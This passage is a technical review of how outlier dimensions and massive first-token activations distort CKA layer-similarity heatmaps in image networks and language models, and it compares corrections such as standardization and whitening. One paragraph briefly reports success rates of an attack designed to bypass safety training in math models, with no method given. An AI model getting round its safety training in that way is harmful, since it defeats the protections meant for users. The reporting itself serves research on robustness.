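An extreme first token can also dominate the vector that researchers get by averaging the tokens of a word or text. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first averaged over all tokens and got a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. This happened in models that process text from left to right, such as Qwen2 and Phi-3, so the reported similarities for those models exclude the first token.

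Sun and colleagues explain why the first token's activation hardly depends on the text. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every input, which moves it toward the direction that triggers a massive activation.

An outlier in one token can dominate a word's average. Suppose two unrelated words each take up four tokens, and the first token of each has a value of 1,000 in the same dimension. Each word's average then has a value of 250 in that dimension. If the other 767 dimensions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and are independent across tokens, they add about 192 to the average's squared length. The cosine between the two averages is then about 62,500/62,692, or 0.997.

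Centering would remove this constant only if every word had the same number of tokens, in which case linear CKA would be largely unaffected. Cárdenas Piepereit does not report CKA with and without the first token, so we can't estimate the effect on CKA from this experiment.

In one case from the same study, outliers may have lowered CKA. CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base was only 0.013 to 0.015, but it was 0.81 to 0.82 between copies of the same models with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributed the trained models' lower score to a few large dimensions but did not test this explanation by removing them.

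The low scores fit that explanation. The comparison used 24 word pairs, so each representation matrix had at most 48 rows. If one direction dominated in each model and the two directions were unrelated, CKA with 48 rows would be about 1/47, or 0.02, by chance.

The high scores for the untrained models probably come from CKA's small-sample bias instead. With 48 inputs and 768 independent dimensions of equal variance, two unrelated representations have an expected CKA of about 768/(768 + 48), or 0.94. Removing outliers from the trained models could therefore raise their CKA without showing that they had become more alike.

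### Why the effects differ

Models differ in how much variance their outliers hold. In *Latent Performance Profiling*, the largest dimension held 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the model, and the top five together held 4% to 31%. CKA squares the variances, which magnifies the difference. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, an outlier with 1% of the variance has a CKA weight of at most 29%, while one with 17% can have a weight of 99%. You therefore can't use a result from one model to predict how much another model's score will change.

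How much scores change depends on the tokens compared as well as the model. Owen and colleagues found that massive activations in several Gemma 3 models persist without a start token but are much smaller. A study that excludes first tokens, as Cárdenas Piepereit's final analysis does, removes many extreme values before it deletes any dimensions.

The direction of the change depends on whether the two representations share the outliers. Chan and colleagues deleted the five highest-variance dimensions before using CKA to compare clean and corrupted text, and they do not report scores with those dimensions included. Timkey and van Schijndel's Euclidean results suggest that the deletion had a large effect on the scores, because three such dimensions determined most of the distances in GPT-2's middle layers. If first tokens have nearly the same extreme activation in clean and corrupted text, CKA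 on all the dimensions would have stayed close to 1 and hidden much of the damage that Chan and colleagues wanted to measure.

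## What does this mean for conclusions drawn from layer-similarity heatmaps?

A layer-similarity heatmap shows the CKA score for every pair of layers, within one model or between two. Researchers use these heatmaps to conclude that some layers are redundant, that two models have converged, or that fine-tuning changed only part of a network. If a few dimensions or inputs dominate the scores, the same patterns can appear for other reasons. The best-documented case is in image networks, where the researchers who discovered one such pattern later found its cause.

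### Block structure in image networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained ResNets of many depths and widths. ResNets are image classifiers that, like transformers, add the output of each group of layers to a running sum. The heatmaps of the larger networks contained a big bright square, which they called the block structure, meaning that a long run of consecutive layers all scored as highly similar. Smaller networks also developed a block structure when trained on fewer images, so what mattered was network size relative to the amount of training data.

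Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance. A map of how closely the layers' first components aligned looked much like the CKA heatmap, and removing the first component from every layer nearly erased the block. In networks without a block, the first component explained little of the variance and the two maps did not look alike.

The block suggested that many layers were redundant, and two tests partly supported this. Linear probes improved steadily with depth in networks without a block, but hardly improved inside one. Deleting parts of the network's middle stage barely reduced test accuracy in networks with a block, but reduced it more in networks without one. However, each layer in the block still computed a nonlinear function rather than simply copying its input, since its units switched on and off about as often as units elsewhere.

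Comparisons between training runs were harder to explain. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architecture from different random seeds, every run had a block of similar layers, but the layers in one run's block were not similar to those in another's, although layers outside the blocks were similar across runs.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, by the same three researchers, traces the block to particular inputs. They measured how far each test image lay along the first principal component. A few images had values orders of magnitude above the median, and the same images stood out in every layer of the block. These "dominant datapoints" also looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed.

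To check that color was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues made solid-color images by filling the whole frame with the color of an image's top left pixel. Solid blue activated the first network even more strongly than the original photographs did, while solid white activated it much less. The second network responded more strongly to white than to blue.

Excluding the most dominant 10% of images from the CKA computation removed the block in all three ResNet-164 runs, and in one run excluding 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block depended on which images were in the representation matrix. The block also disappeared when CKA used a cosine or Gaussian kernel instead of the linear kernel, which had produced the strongest blocks.

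A small calculation shows why the block differed between seeds. Suppose that 10% of the images dominate in each of two networks, but the two groups don't overlap because one network responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white. Within each network, the layers share the same dominant images, so CKA is close to 1. Between the networks, CKA approaches the squared correlation between membership in the two groups, which is (0.1/0.9)², or about 0.012, so the networks look almost unrelated.

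Nguyen and colleagues do not regard the block as noise, since background color is a real property of the dataset. Randomly altering the colors during training shrank the block. But when they penalized any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance, the block vanished and accuracy held steady or rose slightly, for example from 94.3% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1% to 75.1% on the harder CIFAR-100. Networks from different training runs also became more similar to one another. They caution that the penalty could have affected accuracy in other ways. Their experiments used large networks trained on small image datasets, and they left language models to later work.

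### Training a network to produce a chosen heatmap

Davari and colleagues asked how much a CKA heatmap can change while accuracy stays the same. They took a small CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it further to match a target heatmap while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Whenever validation accuracy fell too far, the procedure put more weight on preserving the outputs.

| Target heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, Gaussian kernel |
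|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers produced layer-similarity heatmaps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a sword, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In an experiment more directly related to the block structure, they gave wide ResNets almost the same heatmap as a narrow one, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

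These results show that two networks can be equally accurate but have very different heatmaps, so you can't tell from a heatmap alone which layers a network needs. The training in this experiment directly rewarded the chosen pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading heatmaps. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the network computes its answers in the same way as before. Its activations did change, and CKA may have measured that change correctly. The variance penalty used by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to normal practice because it didn't specify a heatmap, and it also produced networks that were equally accurate with and without a block in their heatmaps.

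### From background colors to first tokens

In transformers, first tokens with massive activations act much like the dominant images, which had blue or white backgrounds. The dominant images varied from seed to seed, but first tokens play this role in many language models. Similarity scores between language models may therefore be too high when first tokens are included, whereas scores between the image networks were low.

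*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much variance the first principal component explains at each layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. The component explains 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 59% at layer 2, between 91% and 93% at layers 3 to 7, and 6% after the final normalization. At layer 4, it accounts for more than 99.9% of the CKA weight. In three untrained copies of the model, the first component explains only about 4% to 5% of the variance throughout.

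Larger Pythia models show blocks of mutually similar layers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) found three in Pythia 6.9B: the first three layers, the last layer on its own, and everything in between. An outlier is a likely cause, because Li and Subramani found that one component explains at least 90% of the variance in that model's middle layer. A heatmap without the first component would test this, but Brown and colleagues did not report one.

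The dominant direction does not explain every pattern. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how CKA changes from layer to layer in LLaMA-2 models. The first component stayed almost the same across layers, and the sharp drops in CKA at layers 4 and 12 came mainly from changes in the second and third components. The drops were no longer visible when the comparison included the top ten components.

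### Redundant middle layers

A massive activation that persists from an early layer to a late one can produce a block that looks like redundancy.

*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports a large middle block in 13 language models. Among layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs outnumber adjacent ones by a factor of 3.6 (Qwen3-4B) to 15.9 (SmolLM3-3B). The paper concludes that functional similarity between distant layers is widespread.

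The ratios offer a rough check on the role of outliers. A single block of *m* layers has (*m* − 2)/2 non-adjacent pairs for each adjacent pair, so a ratio of 15.9 corresponds to a block of about 34 layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, massive activations last from layer 5 to about layer 44. If they dominated every score, the ratio would be at least 15, but the reported ratio is 4.35. A shared massive activation therefore probably did not determine that model's heatmap, although it could have done so for other models.

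The same paper used layer similarity to compress Qwen2.5-7B from 28 layers to 14. Grouping layers by cosine similarity worked better than grouping them by CKA (35.01 against 48.92, where lower is better), which the paper attributes to cosine similarity comparing layers one example at a time. Outliers may be a related reason, because a few extreme examples can dominate CKA but not an average of cosines, which gives every example equal weight. Repeating the CKA grouping without extreme tokens would test this explanation.

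Some of the redundancy between layers can be real even when an outlier dimension inflates their similarity. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the cosine between a token's activations at different layers in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, and in the more conventional Llama 3.1 8B. LLaDA's early layers were almost identical over stretches of more than 15 layers, but much of this similarity disappeared when the largest outlier dimension was removed. Removing one dimension from Llama made little difference. Yet LLaDA's early layers tolerated pruning well, as one would expect from the original similarity scores.

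Deleting layers and measuring the damage is the most direct check. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) found that in all seven models tested, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to depend less on each other's computation, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66. But the paper concludes that high similarity doesn't guarantee safe removal, because a layer that hardly interacts with others can still make a large contribution of its own.

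*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that models with half their layers removed answered multiple-choice science questions no better than chance. Yet the remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original model. The high scores could come from a shared outlier or from real similarity in features that don't help to choose an answer.

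A safer use of the heatmap is to shortlist layers for testing. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses blocks of consecutive layers with high CKA to pick candidates in two robot-control models, then removes those layers and fine-tunes the smaller model to see whether it still works. This directly tests whether the model can do without the layers, so the result holds even if an outlier dimension caused the high CKA.

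Blocks can also suggest the opposite, that a model has more specialized, modular stages. *Logic Before Language* (2026) interpreted them this way after finding the clearest blocks in a model that had trained on formal logic before text. However, the model's variance was also concentrated in fewer directions, which could sharpen the blocks even if the layers were no more specialized. Recomputing the heatmap without the top few components would help separate the two explanations.

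### Converging models

Both shared and one-sided outliers could affect the results of *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which Usama and Chang compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They report that models are more alike on problems that most of them fail (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solve (0.830). They also report that CKA falls from 0.875 before the layer where a probe can first predict whether the answer will be correct to 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

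The methods section describes centering the activations but doesn't mention handling outlier dimensions. Using only the last token of each problem avoids most of the massive activations, but not dimensions that vary widely on every token. The low score in the later layers could partly reflect outliers that differ between models. Removing each model's highest-variance dimensions and recomputing the scores before and after the decision point would show how much of the gap remains.

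Dominant directions could also affect the comparison with untrained models. Randomly initialized models had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), and Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart. But training can create dominant directions, as it did in Pythia-160M. If these directions differ between models, they could lower CKA even while the other dimensions become more alike.

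A second measure supports their interpretation. The overlap between each problem's nearest neighbors in two models was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435) and for hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). A few extreme inputs have little effect on this measure because they mostly change their own lists of neighbors. But a dimension that varies widely across all inputs can still influence every list, so this support is not decisive.

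An untrained baseline is worth computing in any study of convergence. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier with a network trained on random labels and with an untrained network. The early layers scored as highly similar in both comparisons, although their filters were visibly different.

Low scores can have trivial causes too. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 between token embeddings and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. But if every prompt ended with the same token, such as the end of a chat template, its embedding would be the same for all 800 problems, and centering would reduce the matrix to zeros. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) found this problem in RoBERTa, where the first layer appeared to transform its input completely because the analysis used a special token that begins every text. Including or excluding that layer in fine-tuning changed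 performance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

### Matching layers

Researchers usually match a layer of one model to the layer of another that gives the highest CKA. If a shared outlier dimension dominates the CKA score, all the candidates score close together, and small differences in that dimension determine which layer is chosen.

Suppose an outlier dimension has a CKA weight of 0.93 in every layer, and we compare two candidate layers with a target layer. On the other dimensions, the first candidate has a CKA of 0.8 with the target and the second has 0.4. If the outlier is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in both cases, the overall scores are 0.986 and 0.958. But if the outlier's correlation is 0.985 for the first candidate and 1 for the second, both score 0.958, so a difference of 0.015 in one dimension's correlation cancels a twofold difference in CKA on the rest.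 This may be why so many student layers had the same best match in the Qwen3 comparison by Yang and colleagues.

Researchers can check a match between layers by looking at how far the best similarity score is above the second best, and whether the same layer scores highest on different texts and without the outlier dimensions. They can also test the match functionally with model stitching, which feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers and measures how well the combination works.

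Low similarity deserves the same scrutiny as high similarity. Brown and colleagues found that the intermediate layers of Pythia 2.8B had low CKA with those of every other Pythia model of at least a billion parameters. They note that some aspects of its architecture break the family's usual pattern and suggest that its features diverge early. Outliers that fall on different tokens in this model could also lower the scores. Removing the outliers from each model would distinguish the two explanations.

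### Fine-tuning and late layers

Several studies report that fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found this for all the models and tasks it examined. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that after fine-tuning for translation, a model's early layers remained almost perfectly aligned with those of the original, while its late layers diverged.

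Massive activations could make a heatmap look as if fine-tuning changed only the last layers, even if it changed every layer equally. These activations depend little on the text and may stay almost the same after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the CKA of the ordinary dimensions to 0.6 at every depth. In layers where an unchanged outlier has a weight of 0.93, the overall score is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.6, or about 0.97. Once a late layer cancels the outlier, the score drops to 0.6.

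To test whether a few high-variance dimensions are raising CKA in the early and middle layers, researchers can remove the same dimensions from the original and fine-tuned models' representations, or leave out first tokens, and see whether the scores fall. They can also restore the original weights in a group of the fine-tuned model's layers. If restoring the middle layers undoes the benefit of fine-tuning, those layers changed in an important way, even if their CKA is high.

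In the translation study, CKA between models fine-tuned for different languages often stayed above 0.95 on the source side, even at layer 36, but sometimes fell below 0.20 on the target side. A canceled outlier would not easily explain this difference. Depth alone can't account for it, since both comparisons include the same late layers. For outliers to explain it, they would have to behave differently on source and target text.

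*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* also froze selected components during fine-tuning and measured the effect on performance, so its claims about causal importance don't depend on CKA alone.

### Conclusions with other support

A conclusion is less vulnerable to outliers when researchers test it with an intervention. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* used linear CKA to find the layers whose relation to the rest of the model changed most during reasoning training. In each of six models, the method selected one continuous span covering 15% to 35% of the layers. The analysis includes every valid token, and the paper describes no step for handling outliers. Most of the measurements were taken inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, many of them after normalization, so massive activations in the residual stream may affect them less.

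The researchers then copied the weights of each span into an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on three sets of math problems. In all 18 combinations of model and problem set, the selected span beat the average of the other positions tested. These gains would stand even if outliers had distorted the CKA scores, but they show only that the weights in those layers are useful, not that the model's organization changed there. The selected span also depended on the inputs. When the researchers chose spans using problems from a 2025 math competition, the selected span beat the average of three random ones in only one of six models.

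A conclusion drawn from a heatmap is also more credible when a different kind of measure supports it. Brown and colleagues studied BERT models that had learned the same language task equally well but differed on a harder version of it. CKA separated the models that did well on the harder version from those that did poorly, but only in the later layers. Stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, also placed the difference there. Joining models from different groups reduced accuracy when the join came after about 75% of the layers, but not when it came early. An outlier dimension could distort the CKA result, but it would not by itself reduce the stitched models' accuracy.

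Sometimes a study's explanation depends on the heatmap but its main result doesn't. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheaper training makes models more vulnerable. Among the math models tested, one attack designed to bypass safety training succeeded 92% of the time against a conventionally trained model and at least 99% of the time against two models with simplified training. These success rates don't involve CKA. But Liu and colleagues also found that neighboring layers became similar earlier in the two more vulnerable models, and they suggest that less differentiated layers help explain the weakness.

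They do not mention outliers when describing how they compute CKA, but their image experiments give a reason to check for them. When networks were trained on a smaller, carefully selected set of images, their late layers were more similar to one another, but their participation ratio fell, from 28.5 to 10.8 on CIFAR-10. A few stronger directions could therefore account for some of the added similarity. To test this in the language models, one could measure the participation ratio at each layer and recompute the heatmaps without the largest components.

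## Does standardizing or removing dimensions fix the problem?

Changing the activations before computing CKA can keep an outlier from dominating the score. But each change works on only some kinds of outlier, and most discard information about the remaining dimensions. The table shows how six common changes affect the CKA between two 768-dimensional layers that share one outlier and are otherwise unrelated. Without the outlier, their CKA would be 0.

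| Change before computing CKA | Outlier in one dimension, all tokens | Same outlier spread evenly over all dimensions | Outlier in one dimension, first tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Standardize each dimension | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| Drop the highest-variance dimension | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Remove the top principal component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out first tokens | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
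| Center, then scale each row to length 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Whiten (equal variance in every direction) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These are population values. The first two outliers have a variance of 100, and the third has the value 113 at one token in 128.

### Standardizing each dimension

Because CKA already centers the data, standardization (z-scoring) changes only the scale of each dimension. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariances in the column formula into correlations:

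$$\mathrm{CKA}_z=\frac{\|R_{XY}\|_F^2}{\|R_{XX}\|_F\,\|R_{YY}\|_F}$$

Here $R_{XY}$ contains the correlation of every dimension of *X* with every dimension of *Y*.

Standardizing the dimensions works very well on the three cases of the 768-dimension example. A shared outlier counts as only one dimension in 768, so the score falls from 0.93 to 1/768, or about 0.001. For two layers that are identical except for unrelated outliers, the score rises from 0.07 to 767/768, or about 0.999. If one dimension is ten times larger in one layer, standardizing removes the difference in scale and the score rises from 0.30 to 1.

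Standardization improves RSA with squared Euclidean distances in the same way, but heavy-tailed dimensions still count for more than others. For example, a dimension with the value 113 at first tokens has a kurtosis of about 124, so in Pearson-based RSA it counts as much as 31 Gaussian dimensions even after standardization.

Standardization also rescales each dimension separately, so it doesn't remove correlations between outlier dimensions. Suppose 20 dimensions all have the value 113 at first tokens. After standardization, they still have pairwise correlations of 0.99 and form a single principal component with a variance of about 20. Two otherwise unrelated layers with this pattern would have a CKA of 0.34.

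Standardization also amplifies dimensions that barely vary. It multiplies a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100, even if the variation is only noise. Suppose half of the 768 dimensions are identical in two layers, with a variance of 1, and the other half contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Raw CKA is 1.000, but standardized CKA is 0.5.

Such noise can come from the number format. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran their models in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, before computing CKA at higher precision. Near 10, bfloat16 can represent only values 0.0625 apart. If a dimension stays within 0.01 of some value near 10, its recorded variation is either zero or mostly rounding error. If its standard deviation is exactly zero, standardizing would mean dividing by zero, so the researcher has to drop the dimension.

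Standardization also makes the small-sample bias worse, because that bias grows with the number of dimensions that contribute substantially to the score. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers that each have their own outlier dimension get a raw CKA of about 0.07 and a standardized CKA of about 0.43. With 10,000 inputs, the values fall to about 0.007 and 0.07. A high standardized score from a small sample may therefore be very weak evidence that two layers are similar.

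### An outlier that no single dimension shows

If the high-variance direction is instead spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, it still has a variance of 100, and every direction at right angles to it still has a variance of 1. But each dimension has a variance of 1 + 99/768, or about 1.13, so standardization divides every dimension by the same number. Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, so the three scores stay at 0.93, 0.07 and 0.30.

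No single dimension looks unusual here, and any two dimensions have a correlation of only 0.11. A random rotation spreads the high-variance direction less evenly across dimensions, but standardizing them then lowers the direction's CKA weight only from 93% to about 90%.

Standardization can even lower the similarity score of representations that differ only by a rotation. Raw CKA is 1 between a layer with an outlier in one dimension and a copy rotated to spread that outlier evenly across all dimensions. Standardization shrinks the outlier in the original but not in the copy, and CKA falls to 0.30.

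Standardized CKA depends on the choice of coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of single dimensions must be unaffected by every invertible linear map. Standardized CKA is unaffected by rescaling single dimensions, but some invertible linear maps do change it, so some rotations must change it too. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the individual coordinates are meaningful.

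In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible maps, applied just before a layer's nonlinear function, can be undone by another map just after it. For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, these are the maps that reorder the dimensions and multiply each by a positive number. Without a nonlinear function, any invertible map qualifies.

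In a ReLU layer, single dimensions are therefore meaningful but their scales are arbitrary, so standardization suits these layers. Consistent with this, Godfrey and colleagues found that single units in a ReLU image classifier matched human concepts more often than random combinations of units did. The advantage disappeared in networks without an activation function on the output of their residual blocks.

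No such function acts directly on a transformer's residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under its assumptions, two networks that agree up to a linear map must also match in the hidden units of their feed-forward blocks, but they need not match in the coordinates of the residual stream.

The case for standardizing residual-stream activations therefore rests on empirical findings, like those of Elhage and colleagues, that trained transformers have their outliers in single coordinates. To check this for a given model, a researcher can recompute the top principal component's CKA weight after standardizing. If one component still has most of the weight, the outlier is spread over several dimensions.

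### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction in activation space the same variance, not just every coordinate. It replaces the centered *X* with $X(X^\top X)^{-1/2}$. Because the result doesn't depend on the original coordinates, whitening works equally well when the outlier direction is spread across many coordinates.

It also turns linear CKA into canonical correlation analysis. CCA finds the combination of dimensions in *X* and the combination in *Y* that correlate most strongly, then the next strongest pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the correlations are $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_p$ and both layers have *p* dimensions, CKA on the whitened data is their mean square:

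$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{white}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

Applying an invertible linear map to a representation doesn't change its score under this measure, which makes the measure useless when there are too few inputs. Suppose there are as many dimensions as inputs, and *X* is a square, invertible matrix. For any other such matrix *Y*, the matrix $A=X^{-1}Y$ is invertible and $XA=Y$. The measure therefore can't distinguish *X* from *Y*, and both get the same score against any third representation. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every width at or above the number of inputs.

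Whitened CKA can be high for unrelated layers even when there are more inputs than dimensions. For two unrelated layers with 768 random dimensions each, its expected value is 768/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs. That is 0.008 with 100,000 inputs, 0.08 with 10,000, 0.77 with 1,000, and 1 with 769.

Whitening also gives the smallest principal component as much weight as the largest, so noise directions get full weight. When Kornblith and colleagues matched layers between image classifiers, the mean squared canonical correlation found the right layer only 10.6% of the time, whereas linear CKA almost always found it. The canonical correlation measure did better on their transformers, but it did not reflect the difference in feature scale between the attention and feed-forward sublayers.

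### Duplicated features

A feature can also gain weight by appearing many times, and standardization doesn't correct for that. *Contravariance Theory* uses duplication to construct the linearly equivalent pair mentioned earlier, whose raw CKA of $2M/(M^2+1)$ tends to 0 as *M* grows.

Networks A and B both represent the same two uncorrelated features. Network A has *M* copies of the first and one of the second, while network B has one copy of the first and *M* of the second. Each network splits a feature's outgoing weights among its copies, so the next layer receives the same input in both. Every copy has the same variance, so standardizing doesn't change the score.

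The paper's remedy is an axis-quotiented version of CKA, which counts each distinct feature once. If $f_j$ is the list of feature *j*'s values across the inputs, *C* is the centering matrix and there are *m* distinct features, it replaces the Gram matrix with

$$K_{\text{ax}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{(Cf_j)(Cf_j)^\top}{\|f_j\|^2}$$

In the example, both networks have the same two features, so the score is 1. The paper proves that this holds for any two networks that are linearly equivalent at two adjacent layers, have no redundant units, and meet some technical conditions.

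The denominator uses each feature's length before centering, so a feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 contributes 1/101 as much to the matrix as a feature with a mean of 0. Unlike z-scoring, this doesn't amplify features that are almost constant.

However, weighting all features equally ignores any difference in their importance. The paper offers a second version that weights each feature by the resources needed to produce it and by how strongly the next layer uses it, but the researcher must choose how to measure those resources. Both versions also need a list of distinct features. Hidden units can supply one, but the theory does not treat the coordinates of the residual stream, where the outliers are, as distinct features. The paper leaves empirical tests of its corrected scores to future work.

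### Dropping the largest dimensions

Deleting the *k* highest-variance dimensions preserves the relative scale of the others and doesn't amplify noise. Like standardization, it works only if outliers are confined to single coordinates.

Chan and colleagues used this method to study how corrupted text affects GPT-2. They sampled 300 passages, cut them to 128 tokens, and corrupted them in six ways, including typos, random tokens and shuffling. At each layer, they removed the five dimensions that varied most on the clean text, then computed CKA between the clean and corrupted activations. Typos and random characters lowered CKA most, while shuffling left it fairly high.

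They report only the treated scores, test no other value of *k* and don't explain why they chose five, so we can't tell how much the ranking of the six corruptions depends on removing exactly five dimensions. Four of the corruptions can also change how the text splits into tokens. This misaligns the rows, which can lower CKA with or without outliers.

Fang and colleagues compared a student model with six teachers at all 28 depths, using 24,568 token positions. They published one set of CKA curves that uses every dimension and another that sets the 1% of dimensions with the largest mean absolute activation to zero, chosen separately in each model and block. That is 15 of 1,536 dimensions in the smaller models and 36 of 3,584 in the larger ones. Setting a dimension to zero has the same effect on CKA as deleting it.

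Ranking by variance would avoid the problems with mean absolute value described earlier. In a comparison like the GPT-2 one, ranking each dimension by the larger of its two variances would also help, because a dimension that becomes extreme only on corrupted text would still rank high.

Clipping is a milder alternative. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* limits the five highest-variance dimensions to within three standard deviations of their means before computing the participation ratio and a related measure. Applied to CKA, this would help when a dimension's variance comes from rare extremes. For example, the dimension with the value 113 at first tokens would drop from 93% of the weight to about 8%. Clipping would barely affect a high-variance dimension with Gaussian values, because so few of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean that its variance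 would fall by only 0.5%.

### Removing the top principal component

This is the only change in the table that lowers all three scores to exactly 0. It works for an outlier in any direction and doesn't require a list of dimensions.

Every representation has a top component, whether or not it has an outlier, so removing that component could delete the strongest structure two networks share. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, found that the large components were similar across training runs.

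Removing components also has no clear stopping point. Suppose the components' standard deviations fall off smoothly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first component has 92% of the CKA weight. Once it is removed, the second has 76% of the remaining weight, and once that is removed too, the third has 62%. Each removal changes the score a great deal and leaves another dominant component. In the 768-dimension example, by contrast, one removal leaves 767 equal components. A large gap between the first and second eigenvalues is therefore better evidence of an outlier than a large first eigenvalue.

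### Leaving out outlying tokens

If the extreme values occur only at first tokens, leaving those tokens out discards very little information about the text. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity among tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B. The tokens' representations varied before the block that creates the massive activations but pointed in nearly the same direction after it, so the discarded rows are close to copies of one another.

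The removal has to be thorough, though. Suppose that after dropping first tokens, one token in 10,000 still has a massive activation, perhaps at a period or a newline. A value of −300 there would give its dimension 12% of the CKA weight, and a value of −1,211, which Raman and colleagues measured in Llama 2 13B, would give it 97%.

A rule based on position, such as dropping the first token of every text, has the advantage that researchers can set it before seeing any scores. They can also drop any other token that meets a published definition of a massive activation in either model.

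### Scaling rows and reading after normalization

Some researchers divide each row by its length before computing CKA, so every row has the same length, however extreme its values. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing image models with a shared set of reference models. In the table, row scaling lowers the score for the first-token outlier from 0.91 to 0.04. Like cosine distance, it does little about an outlier that varies on all tokens.

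The order of centering and scaling can matter a lot. The table assumes centering comes first, whereas the vision paper scales first. If the first-token value were 9,000 instead of 113, scaling first would still give a CKA of about 0.04, but centering first would give about 0.97. The dimension's mean would be about 70, so centering would put about −70 in every ordinary row, and that one entry would account for most of the row's length.

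Suppose the outlier that varies on all tokens has a mean of 100 as well as a variance of 100. It then accounts for nearly all of each row's length, so dividing by that length makes its value almost constant. Scaling first lowers CKA from 0.93 to less than 0.001, while centering first still gives 0.90. Scaling first works better here, but only because this outlier has a large mean.

Reading activations after a normalization layer has much the same effect, because the layer divides each token's vector by a measure of its size. At a token with a massive activation, a few coordinates determine that size, so the division shrinks all the others. Sun and colleagues found that this largely erases the differences between such tokens.

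Most normalization layers multiply each dimension by a learned weight after normalizing. An engineer could move these weights into the next layer's matrix without changing the model's output, but CKA measured after the normalization layer would change. The score therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of where to store the weights.

Papers differ on where they measure activations, and different labels can refer to the same vector. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used CKA to train four-bit versions of language models to resemble the originals. They used the outputs of whole blocks instead of activations from before normalization, because outliers and the scale of the residual stream strongly affect pre-normalization activations. But in a standard transformer, a block's output is the same vector that enters the next block's normalization layer, so this choice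 doesn't avoid the outliers. Fang and colleagues state explicitly that they measured the last block before the final normalization, although their training matched the state after it.

### Choosing how many dimensions to remove

The choice of *k* can decide the result. Suppose two layers share an outlier with variance 100, and each also has its own unrelated outlier with variance 80. The other 766 dimensions each have variance 1, and together they give a CKA of 0.5.

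| Dimensions removed from each layer | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 |

A researcher could make the layers look different by removing one dimension, or alike by removing none. Only the score at *k* = 2 measures the similarity of the other 766 dimensions, and it stays near 0.50 if *k* increases further. A score that stays stable as *k* increases is a better guide than the highest or lowest score. If the score never settles, as with the smoothly decaying components above, there is no clear set of outliers to remove and no single corrected score to report.

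It's safer to choose the rule before computing the scores of interest, using either separate texts or a comparison with a known answer, such as matching the layers of two models that differ only in their random seed. The same rule should apply to every pair of layers. A rule that removes more dimensions from some pairs than from others can create a pattern in a heatmap by itself.

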